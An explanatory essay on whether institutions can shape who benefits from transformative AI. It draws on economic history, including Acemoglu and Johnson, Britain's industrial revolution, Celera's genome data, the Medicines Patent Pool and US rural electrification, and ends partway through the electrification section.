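# Can institutions shape who benefits from transformative AI? Lessons from the IAEA and other international bodies

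## What does it mean for institutions to shape AI's benefits?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many proposals for governing it assume that the rules and organisations people build around a technology affect how much good it does and who benefits. Several use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, which since 1957 has inspected nuclear sites and helped its member states use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. The assumption is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false.

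### The main terms

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy popularised the phrase "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for possible future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines the technology by its effects rather than its capabilities, so even a system of modest ability would qualify if whole economies reorganised around it. In practice, people use the phrase more loosely. According to *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers mean change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean the far larger change that Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy came to think that most newcomers misread its definition, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar.

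A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people use across most of the economy. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses three criteria for such technologies from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg: they suit many different tasks, yield gains over a long period, and prompt further inventions that make the original more valuable. AI may soon meet all three. If it does, people will get its benefits through hospitals, farms, schools and banks, which already have their own rules, and no single law or ministry will govern them all.

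An institution is a lasting set of rules that shapes what people, firms or states do, often with an organisation to run it. Patent law and income tax are institutions, but a single decision, such as a firm's choice to give away one invention, is not. An international body, such as the IAEA, is an organisation that several states set up together, with its own rules for membership, voting and finances.

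### From a discovery to a benefit

Suppose an AI system designs a new malaria drug. People gain from it only if someone produces the drug, it reaches patients, its value does not all go to a few, and no accident or war wipes out the gain. Different rules matter for each condition.

The malaria drug first has to be produced, and finding a promising molecule is only the start. Someone has to direct the AI system at malaria, then pay for laboratory work and trials in patients. Research funding matters most at this stage because most malaria patients are poor, and a firm that expects small sales has little reason to start. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, similarly worry that developers of the most advanced AI may not focus on global needs. Faster design also doesn't remove the later stages. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction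 for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. If he is right, public money for trials could do more for the malaria drug than a better model would.

Once the drug exists, patents and export rules affect who gets it. A patent lets its owner stop others from making the drug for a number of years, or license them to make it on terms the owner chooses. Governments can also restrict access. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that states may restrict cross-border data flows and treat scientific discoveries as strategic assets instead of public goods.

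Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use two older inventions to illustrate what is at stake. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Doctors adopted the instrument widely only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn, who had invented a similar one independently, published his design in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, filed an open patent on Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt in 1959, so rival manufacturers could copy it without paying royalties. Estimates of the lives the belt has saved in the United States alone range from 250,000 to 350,000. These cases are good evidence that an owner's decision can delay a benefit or speed it up, but they are weaker evidence about institutions, because the inventions are more than three centuries apart and a private owner made the decisive choice in both.

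The next step is dividing the gain, which taxes and ownership affect. Suppose a course of the malaria drug costs $2 to make and a family would pay up to $100 for it. The gain from treating the patient is $98. At a price of $3, the family keeps $97 of that gain and the owner gets $1. At $90, the family keeps $10 and the owner gets $88. The owner's share may go to private shareholders, to the treasury of whichever country taxes the profit, or to the public if a public fund holds the shares.

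At $90, however, many families could not pay at all, so a rule for dividing the benefits would also change how many people the drug reaches. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more generally that ownership, bargaining power and access change the value of an otherwise identical technical system, so distribution is more than a correction made after production. The effect can cross borders. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Athey and Morton in which workers in countries that import AI from monopolistic suppliers lose both jobs and purchasing power. This result is theoretical, and how far it applies depends on how concentrated the supply of AI turns out to be.

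Protection is the last step. AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for peaceful or harmful ends. Ho and colleagues note that existing systems can already advance drug discovery and invent or reinvent dangerous chemicals. The system that designed the malaria drug might therefore help someone design a poison. This is why safety rules matter, such as tests before release and limits on who may use the most capable systems. These rules can conflict with the aim of wide access, because a limit that keeps out a poisoner may also keep out a laboratory in a malarial country. A bad patent rule delays a benefit, but a large enough accident or war could cancel the gains from every other step and harm even people who never had access to the technology.

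### Three claims that often travel together

The argument that the world needs a new international body because rules matter depends on three intermediate claims, which advocates sometimes skip. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that institutions affect outcomes. For the malaria drug, this would be true if more patients survived under one patent regime than under another. The best evidence would come from places that were otherwise alike but applied different rules to the same technology, and such places are hard to find. Countries that allow cheap copies of the drug may already have had better clinics, and a careless researcher would then credit the patent rule with lives that the clinics saved. This is a selection effect, a misleading difference that arises because those who join a regime already differed from those who do not.

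Any such comparison relies on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the institution or choice under study. Researchers have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. For example, if another laboratory would have found the same drug two years later, the fund that paid for the research deserves credit for only two years of treatment.

A bolder claim is that people can design institutions to get the outcomes they want. Showing that institutions matter is not enough to support this claim, because their effects may be unintended. Patent law, for example, could have a large effect on malaria deaths even if nobody who drafted it had malaria in mind. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, told the UN Security Council that the race among AI companies "is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic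 chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He may well be right, but that wouldn't show that anyone can write rules that steer those choices as intended. Evidence for design would have to compare what an institution's founders said they wanted before the results came in with what then happened. It would also have to include failed designs, since looking only at surviving institutions makes founders seem wiser than they were. And it would have to address the possibility that powerful states would have brought about the same outcome anyway, and that the institution merely formalized their agreement.

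Another claim is that international bodies are the right place to do this work. Supporting it requires evidence that an international body would do a given task better than national agencies, alliances, firms or markets. Ho and colleagues give reasons to expect that it sometimes would. People can use AI products across borders, and the effects of accidents and misuse also cross borders, so a state that regulates alone may fail to protect even its own territory. States may also hold back from regulating for fear of losing ground to competitors.

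The argument is strongest for protection. It is much weaker for clinical trials and profit taxes, which national governments already handle, though taxing a firm that can move its profits abroad is a partial exception. Even for protection, a gap in national rules does not mean an international body would fill it.

### Who wants such institutions, and who doubts the need

Some of the calls concern benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. The UN's AI Advisory Body called for benefit sharing in 2024 to promote sustainable development and self-determination. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks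 within a year and establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building. One candidate to succeed him wants AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

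On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked the Security Council for international safety standards. Amodei's list, in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), included a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious incidents. These proposals all concern protection from harm. The companies have mostly made general promises about spreading benefits more widely. Dennis and colleagues point out, for example, that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter. The industry is also divided, as the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

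Academic proposals are more specific. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, sketch four kinds of body: a commission of experts, an organisation for safety standards, a partnership to widen access and a joint project for safety research. One of them, Robert Trager of Oxford, returned to the subject in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race", 2026). He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of development, and regards a new international body for AI standards as the realistic option in the short term. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, both at Google DeepMind, argue on moral grounds that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They leave open how to bring that about, so a reader could accept their argument and still prefer markets or foreign aid to a new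 organisation.

Some doubt that anyone needs to act, because markets may spread AI widely without help. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Meta's Llama 2, a freely available language model, had been downloaded in more than 150 countries, and the price of using leading models was falling. But Dennis and colleagues also calculated that moderate monthly use of a leading model through its developer's paid service cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Those prices are already old, and leading models may become affordable in such countries. Waiting is less likely to fix a lack of infrastructure, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a figure of two billion people without internet access. Cheap access to a chatbot is also poor evidence that the malaria drug would spread widely, because the drug needs trials, factories and clinics as well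 as software.

Other sceptics agree that there is a need but doubt the proposed remedy. Rich states have a weak record of keeping promises to share. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues add that wider access to powerful systems could make misuse easier, and that states with AI to offer could use it to pressure states without it. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Guterres, himself an advocate, concedes that the UN and other institutions founded after the Second World War are not adequately equipped for a shift of power from states to a small number of companies.

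At the Security Council meeting in September, the United States opposed a global regulatory body for AI. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate mainly by exchanging best practices. One can hold that position and still believe that institutions matter a great deal and that people can design them well. The US position also affects what any proposal would have to offer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out the fairness argument that people everywhere carry some of the risk from AI and so should share in its benefits, but it also observes that many international agreements look more like deals. If AI follows that pattern, the countries that lead in the technology will want something in return for sharing it.

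## Do institutions decide what a technology does to a society?

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own properties largely fix its social effects. If it is right, AI will lead to much the same society whatever rules govern it. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue the opposite in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gained from a thousand years of inventions. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for related work on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

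### How higher productivity becomes higher wages

Acemoglu and Johnson think that when a machine lets each worker produce more, wages rise only under two conditions. The technology has to create new work for people as well as take some away, so that employers go on competing for staff. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

Electricity eventually met both conditions. *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, by the economist Joshua Gans, retells their account. Engineers reorganised factories around specialised electrical machines, which created jobs such as welding and punching, and the extra output required clerks, managers and sales staff. Even so, workers did not do especially well in the first four decades of the twentieth century. The gains spread widely only after the Second World War, when trade unions were strong. In the 1970s and 1980s politics turned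 against the unions, and new kinds of work appeared more slowly.

An example can separate the effect of wage bargaining from the effect of the machine itself. Suppose each worker produces 100 and is paid 60, and then a new machine raises output per worker to 150.

| | Before the machine | Wage stays at 60 | Workers keep a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Wage | 60 | 60 | 90 |
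| Owners' income | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Reinvested, if owners save half | 20 | 45 | 30 |

The machine is the same in the last two columns, but owners more than double their income in one and gain 50% in the other. The difference comes entirely from the wage.

Acemoglu and Johnson claim that power also affects which machines people build. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, illustrates this with a curve of the best combinations of living standards that a society can offer its rich and its poor. A new wage bargain moves the society along the curve, while research choices change the curve itself. If firms and laboratories spend their research money on replacing workers, the available options favour the owners of capital before anyone starts to bargain.

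He supports this with two of his own findings. With Pascual Restrepo, he attributes 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to the uneven effects of automation on different groups of workers. With two other co-authors, he found signs that chief executives who had adopted the idea of "shareholder value", often at business school, paid lower wages. The automation estimate does not show whether firms had an equally profitable alternative. The finding about executives is more useful here because it suggests that managers facing similar markets have some room to choose.

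Choosing a worker-friendly technology in advance may still be hard. In his review of the book for the Times Literary Supplement (2023), the economist Paul Seabright points out that almost every technology helps some groups of workers and replaces others. People can often tell which groups gained after a technology arrives, but predicting this is much harder.

Acemoglu and Johnson worry that firms will use AI for what they call "so-so automation", which replaces people without doing the job much better. Their example is a self-checkout till that works badly. With this kind of automation, workers lose and there is little extra output to share. Gans accepts their general case about power but rejects this forecast. He argues that firms have to reorganise to use AI, so they will adopt it only where the improvement is large, and he cites programmers whose productivity rose by as much as 50% with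 an AI assistant. AI systems have become far more capable since the book appeared, which supports his view on productivity. But it is still unclear who will get the extra output, and Gans remains worried about how unevenly power is spread.

### Why those in power may refuse a better technology

If a technology makes a society richer, the society's rulers could in principle adopt it and keep much of the gain. Acemoglu gives two reasons why they sometimes block it. They may be "economic losers", whose businesses would face new competitors and who could not recover the loss through taxes, or "political losers", who expect to lose power because of the change.

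In the political case, suppose an elite receives 10 a year under the old technology. The new one would bring it 12 a year while it stays in power but only 4 a year if it is overthrown, and there is a 50% chance that this happens after the first year. From then on, the elite can expect an average of 8 a year. Adopting the technology would therefore gain it 2 in the first year and lose it an average of 2 in every later year. In Acemoglu's formula, the elite will refuse the technology if it values next year's income at more than half of this year's. A more patient elite is therefore more likely to refuse, even though patience usually encourages investment.

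Rulers have sometimes reasoned this way openly. The governments of Russia and the Habsburg Empire feared that railways and factories would bring unrest. Friedrich von Gentz, an influential Habsburg official, said that his side did not want the masses to become prosperous and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?" The economic motive was clearer in South Africa, where many Black farmers were prospering in the later nineteenth century. Colonists who wanted cheap labour and less competition took land from them.

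Acemoglu also sets out a small model of how much an elite can gain by taking from workers. The elite takes a share μ of all wages, by monopoly or by force, and workers respond by putting in less effort. A number φ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly to them. The elite's income is highest when

μ* = φ / (1 + φ).

With φ = 1, the elite earns the most by taking half of all wages. If it takes no wages, suppose output is 100 and the elite receives 40 of that as owners of capital. If it takes half of all wages, output falls to about 74, but its own income rises to about 52. If it takes 90%, output falls to about 37 and its income to about 35, less than the 40 it received when it took nothing. An elite may still take more than half, because workers who do not trust its promises will hold back effort anyway. This is why Acemoglu thinks limits on rulers can make a whole economy richer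 as well as fairer. The model is an illustration, though, and the size of the effect depends entirely on how strongly workers respond.

### The dispute over Britain's industrial revolution

British industrialisation is the main historical example used to support the claim that wages do not simply follow productivity. According to economist Dean Baker's review of *Power and Progress* for the American think tank CEPR, Acemoglu and Johnson describe how much of the early working class worked longer hours in worse conditions and lived in unhealthy cities. They credit the later improvement to workers' growing political power and to trade unions.

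The best-known figures come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, and returned to its old level around 1900.

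Allen attributes the pause to scarce capital rather than to weak unions or the lack of a vote. In his account, the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to grow in line with productivity. His model of this process tracks the historical record closely, so bargaining power isn't needed to explain the pause, although this doesn't rule out that unions and wider voting rights also helped.

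Historians also disagree about how much wages rose. The 12% comes from a series by Charles Feinstein. When Allen applied his own cost-of-living index to Feinstein's money wages, the gain became 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35%, and Gregory Clark at 46.5%, which would mean there was hardly a pause. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen answered Clark by building a new price index from what he considered the best parts of both series, and got a result close to Feinstein's. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein had also allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in cities, and concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

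In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) keeps the pessimistic wage figures but corrects the growth in output per worker to about 39%. He also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share of income. That calculation requires dividing the money wage by the price of what the country produces, whereas dividing it by the price of what workers buy, such as bread and rent, measures living standards.

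These two measures can diverge. If cotton cloth gets cheaper while bread does not, a mill owner must sell more cloth to pay the same wage, but the worker can buy no more bread. This happened in Britain, where export prices fell steeply relative to import prices between 1801 and 1840. Crafts estimates that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4%. Profits took a growing share of national income, but mainly at the expense of landowners. Part of the gain that workers missed therefore probably went to foreigners, who bought British cloth more cheaply.

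Population growth also affects wages. It rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next half century. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about 25%, so even a small rise in wages was a fairly good result. Seabright makes a similar point in the TLS about the Middle Ages, a period in which Acemoglu and Johnson say a small elite took most of the gains. Peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death killed much of the workforce. They fell again more than a century later because the population grew, not because lords had restored feudalism.

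British workers' living standards probably lagged behind output for two generations, which is a serious warning for anyone who expects AI to raise wages quickly. The British case is much weaker evidence that institutions caused or ended the lag, because capital, population and trade can explain a good deal of it.

### When competition removes the choice

In Allen's account, the profits that workers did not receive paid for later growth, so the more generous bargain also leaves less to invest. In the example above, the firm that holds the wage at 60 reinvests 45 per worker, and the firm that pays 90 reinvests 30. Suppose each worker needs equipment worth 300, and both firms expand by hiring more workers on the same terms. The low-wage firm then grows by 15% a year and the other by 10%. After ten years the low-wage firm is about 56% larger than its rival and may be able to undercut it or buy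 it.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe based a theory of technological determinism on this kind of pressure, calling it "military-economic adaptationism". People may choose how to organise a technology, but they compete with others who have chosen differently. Firms that fall behind lose customers, and states may lose wars. The arrangements that last are those that help firms and states compete, whether or not anyone thinks they are fair.

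Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, above all at different scales. A single factory may pay generous wages for years, but far fewer arrangements may survive a century of competition among rival states. The strength of competition matters too. Society has more control over its technology when voters or customs, rather than markets and armies, determine which arrangements last.

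Russia's railways fit this theory better than the theory of political losers on its own. The tsars could hold back industry until Russia lost the Crimean War to Britain, France and their allies in 1856. The government then freed the serfs and began to build railways on a large scale. It still feared revolution, but military weakness had become more dangerous. Seabright gives a much older example of a technology that reshaped power without anyone planning it. Spears and bows helped the weak against the strong more than clubs had, which made prehistoric communities more equal.

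Companies often argue, similarly, that they must automate or lose to competitors. According to Gans, Acemoglu and Johnson reply that countries where workers have more power have made different choices and still have globally competitive businesses. Gans finds this compelling. These countries' experience is good evidence that rich countries have had real room to choose over several decades. It doesn't show whether they could still choose freely if a rival gained a much larger advantage from a harsher arrangement.

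The blog post *No True Scotland* (criticalmaas) adds that premodern societies took surprisingly different technical paths. For example, Cahokia in North America built a complex hierarchy without writing. Such cases are stronger evidence when the society had strong rivals, because an isolated society could keep arrangements that competition would have removed.

Shared rules can widen the choice. If a law makes both firms in the example pay 90, neither can overtake the other by paying less. The pressure then comes from firms abroad, which is one reason some people want international rules for AI. But those rules would stop Dafoe's mechanism only if they covered the competitors who matter most.

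### How much of the value do innovators keep?

Competition can also spread a technology's benefits without any plan to share them. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. As rivals copied new products and methods, prices fell and the innovators' extra profits soon wore away.

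If AI follows the same pattern, most of its value will reach the public even if a few companies sell it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the world needs special institutions for sharing AI's benefits. But 2.2% is an average, and even that share of an innovation worth $10 trillion would be $220 billion. Someone who loses a job to a machine may also be worse off overall, even if the machine makes many goods cheaper.

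The figure also depends on institutions. Nordhaus studied an economy where patents expired and the law restrained monopolies. The malaria drug owner's share of the gain also depended on the price, and the price an owner can charge depends largely on whether rivals can lawfully make the drug.

Baker's main criticism in his CEPR review is that Acemoglu and Johnson treat rising inequality too much as the natural result of markets and technology, which governments then have to correct. He thinks the winners wrote many of the rules themselves. He notes that the US government paid Moderna to develop a Covid vaccine and then let the company control it, which produced five billionaires. He argues that inequality would be far lower without patents and copyright, although he accepts that innovation might slow unless something else rewarded it. Baker shows convincingly that no market is free of institutions.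 His argument also implies that governments can weaken the rules that protect the winners, as well as use taxes and unions.

### Do institutions make whole countries rich?

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson make the still broader claim that institutions explain much of the gap between rich and poor countries. Acemoglu calculates that average income per person in the 12 richest countries is about 63 times that in the 11 poorest. Countries with a stronger rule of law are also much richer, but this alone is weak evidence that institutions made them rich, because a rich country can afford better courts.

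The three economists tried to get round this problem in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) by looking for something that had changed institutions long ago but had no other effect on incomes today. They chose the death rates of European settlers in different colonies. In some places disease killed 10% of settlers a year, and occasionally 50%, so few Europeans settled there. Colonial rulers in those places set up what the economists call extractive institutions, such as forced labour in the mines of Peru and Bolivia. Where many Europeans settled, they resisted such treatment and won property rights and a political voice. The economists argue that both kinds of institution tended to last.

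Acemoglu repeats the test with recent data, using a rule-of-law index that runs from roughly −2 to 2. In a simple comparison of former colonies, countries that score one point higher have about 2.5 times the income per person. When he uses only the differences in the index that settler deaths predict, the estimate rises to about 4.5 times. He thinks institutions may account for as much as half of the income differences among these countries. The higher estimate could mean that the index measures institutions poorly and the simple comparison understates their effect, or that settler deaths are linked to modern incomes in some way other than through institutions.

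*Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) argued that settlers brought their skills and schooling with them, and that these may explain later growth better than limits on government do. It also pointed to poor countries that grew under dictators who chose good policies, then improved their political institutions. *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson, 2014) replied that schooling was itself partly a result of history and institutions. After accounting for this, it found that the effect of institutions remained and that of schooling became much smaller.

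David Albouy (2012) challenged the data, finding that the economists had borrowed death rates from other countries for 36 of the 64 countries in the original study. They had also mixed figures for soldiers on campaign, labourers and bishops, who faced very different risks. After he corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions was no longer reliable. In a reply the same year, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson said that Albouy had thrown out almost 60% of their sample and had classified the military campaigns inconsistently. They also said their result held when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates.

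The debate remains unsettled because the records are thin and the answer depends on which of them to trust. Institutions probably affect long-run prosperity, but the precise size of the effect is uncertain. England's history fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument for institutions. Estimates that adjust for population swings place the start of productivity growth around 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 strengthened Parliament against the Crown.

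Acemoglu believes AI may be a "critical juncture", a period of disruption in which small differences between institutions grow into large ones, as he thinks happened under colonialism and during industrialisation. If so, choices made now could matter for a very long time. But the colonial evidence concerns courts, police, property rights and contracts together, and in this account disease and settlers' resistance shaped these institutions more than any founder's plan did. A government deciding on a single patent rule or access programme for AI will learn more from places that applied different rules to the same technology.

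## What happened when one technology met different rules?

Human gene sequences, HIV medicines, rural electricity and machine tools have each spread under more than one set of rules, but some of the comparisons are stronger than others. Economists ran an experiment with electricity in Kenya, and the sequencing of the same genes by two rival groups came close to one. For machine tools, researchers can compare only whole countries, which also differed in many other ways.

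### Human genes, private and public

Two groups sequenced the human genome at about the same time, working out the order of the chemical units in its DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post each new sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, started sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass them on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. A firm that wanted to sell a product using the data had to negotiate a licence with Celera.

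These restrictions were short-lived. Each of Celera's genes became free to use once the public project had sequenced it again, and the project reached the last one in 2003.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this overlap to test whether the restrictions held back later work. She compared the genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes the public project released that year.

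| | Celera's genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Average scientific papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with a known or suspected link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The table overstates the effect of the restrictions. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers fell from 0.88 per gene to 0.33. The gap in diagnostic tests fell less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

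Williams's cleanest test compares Celera's genes only with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene does not predict the year it was sequenced, so the order was close to random. The number of papers on each group rose in the year its restrictions ended. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers a year, but scientists still knew less about the genes freed in 2003, and that gap lasted for years. This is consistent with a year of restriction causing the loss of a year of research that nobody later made up. Across all her tests, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30%.

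Williams suggests several reasons why Celera and another company might fail to agree on a licence, even when a profitable test based on one of Celera's genes would let both firms gain. Celera could not see what the test cost to develop and might ask for too much. The other company had to reveal its idea to a firm that was developing gene-based products of its own. Many negotiations also seem to have taken place after the company had spent its research money, when it was in a weak position to bargain. Even academics, who did not need a licence for non-commercial work, were sometimes put off. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

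Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20 to 30%. Celera might also never have entered the race without the prospect of selling its data. After the firm announced its plans in 1998, the public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003, and earlier sequencing could have been worth more than the research that the restrictions prevented. Williams does not claim otherwise. She suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum and released the data, which would have rewarded the firm without restricting use of the data.

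The result also doesn't apply to all intellectual property. Celera relied on contracts rather than patents. Williams and Bhaven Sampat later studied gene patents and, in work published in 2019, found that they had no important effect on follow-on research on average.

### HIV medicines

Patents had a much more visible effect on the price of HIV treatment. In 2000, a year of the standard drug combination cost more than $10,000 per patient at the prices charged in rich countries. India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, so Indian firms could lawfully make generic copies. In February 2001 the Indian firm Cipla offered a three-drug combination for about $350 a year. The drugs were the same, so the difference in price had little to do with the technology. India's patent law was only partly responsible for the later fall in prices, because campaigners also pressed the original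 manufacturers to cut their prices and donors began to buy in bulk.

Patients need companies to sell new drugs in their country, as well as low prices. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) cites earlier research by Schankerman and two colleagues, which found that longer and broader patents speed up the launch of new drugs, while price controls delay it. A patent can therefore make a medicine arrive sooner but cost more. In poor countries, a patent may help neither patients nor its owner much, because the market is too small to repay the cost of negotiating a licence. Etravirine, a drug for patients whose HIV resists other treatment, received US approval in 2008, but seven years later it was available in only about a quarter of the middle-income countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

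The Medicines Patent Pool tries to solve this problem without abolishing patents. The global health organisation Unitaid provided most of the money to set it up in 2010. The pool chooses medicines with advice from the World Health Organization and other experts, then asks the patent holders for permission to license them. If they agree, it invites generic firms to apply for licences, which can cover up to 131 low- and middle-income countries. More than 60% of the licences carry no royalty, and about 30% require one, typically 5% of sales. Patent holders take part voluntarily and can exclude their most profitable markets.

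Galasso and Schankerman followed 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. Once a medicine entered the pool for a country, the chance that at least one generic firm had a licence to sell it there rose more than fivefold, compared with medicines and countries outside the pool.

The pool might have chosen medicines that generic firms already wanted. To check this, Galasso and Schankerman used the priority list that the pool drew up in 2010. The pool opened talks over all 83 of the listed products in their data, but only 38.5% entered it. The products for which talks failed give a reasonable idea of what would have happened to the others without the pool. Using them as the comparison gave about the same estimated effect on licensing.

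They handled the choice of countries similarly. Drug companies often refuse to include countries that the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income. The pool covered 56% of the possible combinations of medicine and country for countries up to $500 below that income line, but only 18% for those up to $500 above it. The two groups of countries were alike in population, HIV rates and health spending. This comparison also showed a large increase in licensing.

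Far fewer medicines reached the market than these figures suggest. In the sales data, which leave out sub-Saharan Africa, a medicine in the pool was more than seven times as likely to be licensed, but only 40% more likely to be launched by a licensed firm. Most of the difference comes from the way the pool bundles countries. If a firm wants to sell a drug in ten countries and the pool's licence covers 100, the number of countries with a licence rises by 100, but the number where patients can buy the drug rises by at most ten. The original manufacturers also became less active in countries that the pool covered, which offset some of the new supply. The published version, *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024), also reports much smaller effects on launches and sales than on licensing.

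Even so, patients gained, since generic firms sold more and prices fell. The main weakness of the sales evidence is that it leaves out sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with HIV live. The licensing data do include the region, and they show that the pool made less difference to whether a licence existed in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Mozambique, where so many people have HIV that companies had often made their own deals. It made the most difference in small countries elsewhere, where few companies had made such deals.

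Cheap licences could also do harm if they discouraged companies from developing new drugs. In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, Wang (2019) combined licensing contracts with records of public drug purchases, clinical trials and approvals. According to UMass Amherst, her university, she found that after a compound entered the pool, the supply of generics increased greatly and there were more trials and approved products. These results are encouraging, but the pool's voluntary design probably affected them. Research by Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser suggests that the first US patent pool, for sewing machines, deterred innovation.

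### Electricity on American farms

In 1930, fewer than one in ten American farm households had electricity. The technology was decades old and common in cities, but farms stood far apart, so each mile of line served few customers. In 1935, the Roosevelt administration created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to make low-interest loans to local cooperatives, which built the lines. By 1940, the REA had lent more than $277 million to as many as 600 cooperatives, according to *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* in Technology's Stories.

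The lines spread quickly. Kitchens and Fishback (2015), in *Flip the Switch*, credit the programme with doubling the number of farm homes with electricity within five years. MinnPost (2017) reports that the cost of building a mile of rural line fell from about $2,000 to $600 by 1939. In Minnesota, 30% of farms had electricity in 1940 and almost 80% had it five years later.

Kitchens and Fishback studied how the electricity affected the local economy by relating changes within each county over the 1930s to the amount the REA lent there. The loans raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent a fall in land values during a bad decade for farming. Other parts of the economy gained much less. Borrowers eventually repaid nearly all the loans, so the programme cost taxpayers relatively little.

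The main concern is that the REA probably favoured places with better prospects, because it cared a great deal about whether a cooperative could repay. Comparing a county with its own past accounts for fixed differences between counties, such as soil, but it does not fully rule out that a county was already recovering from the Depression when it applied.

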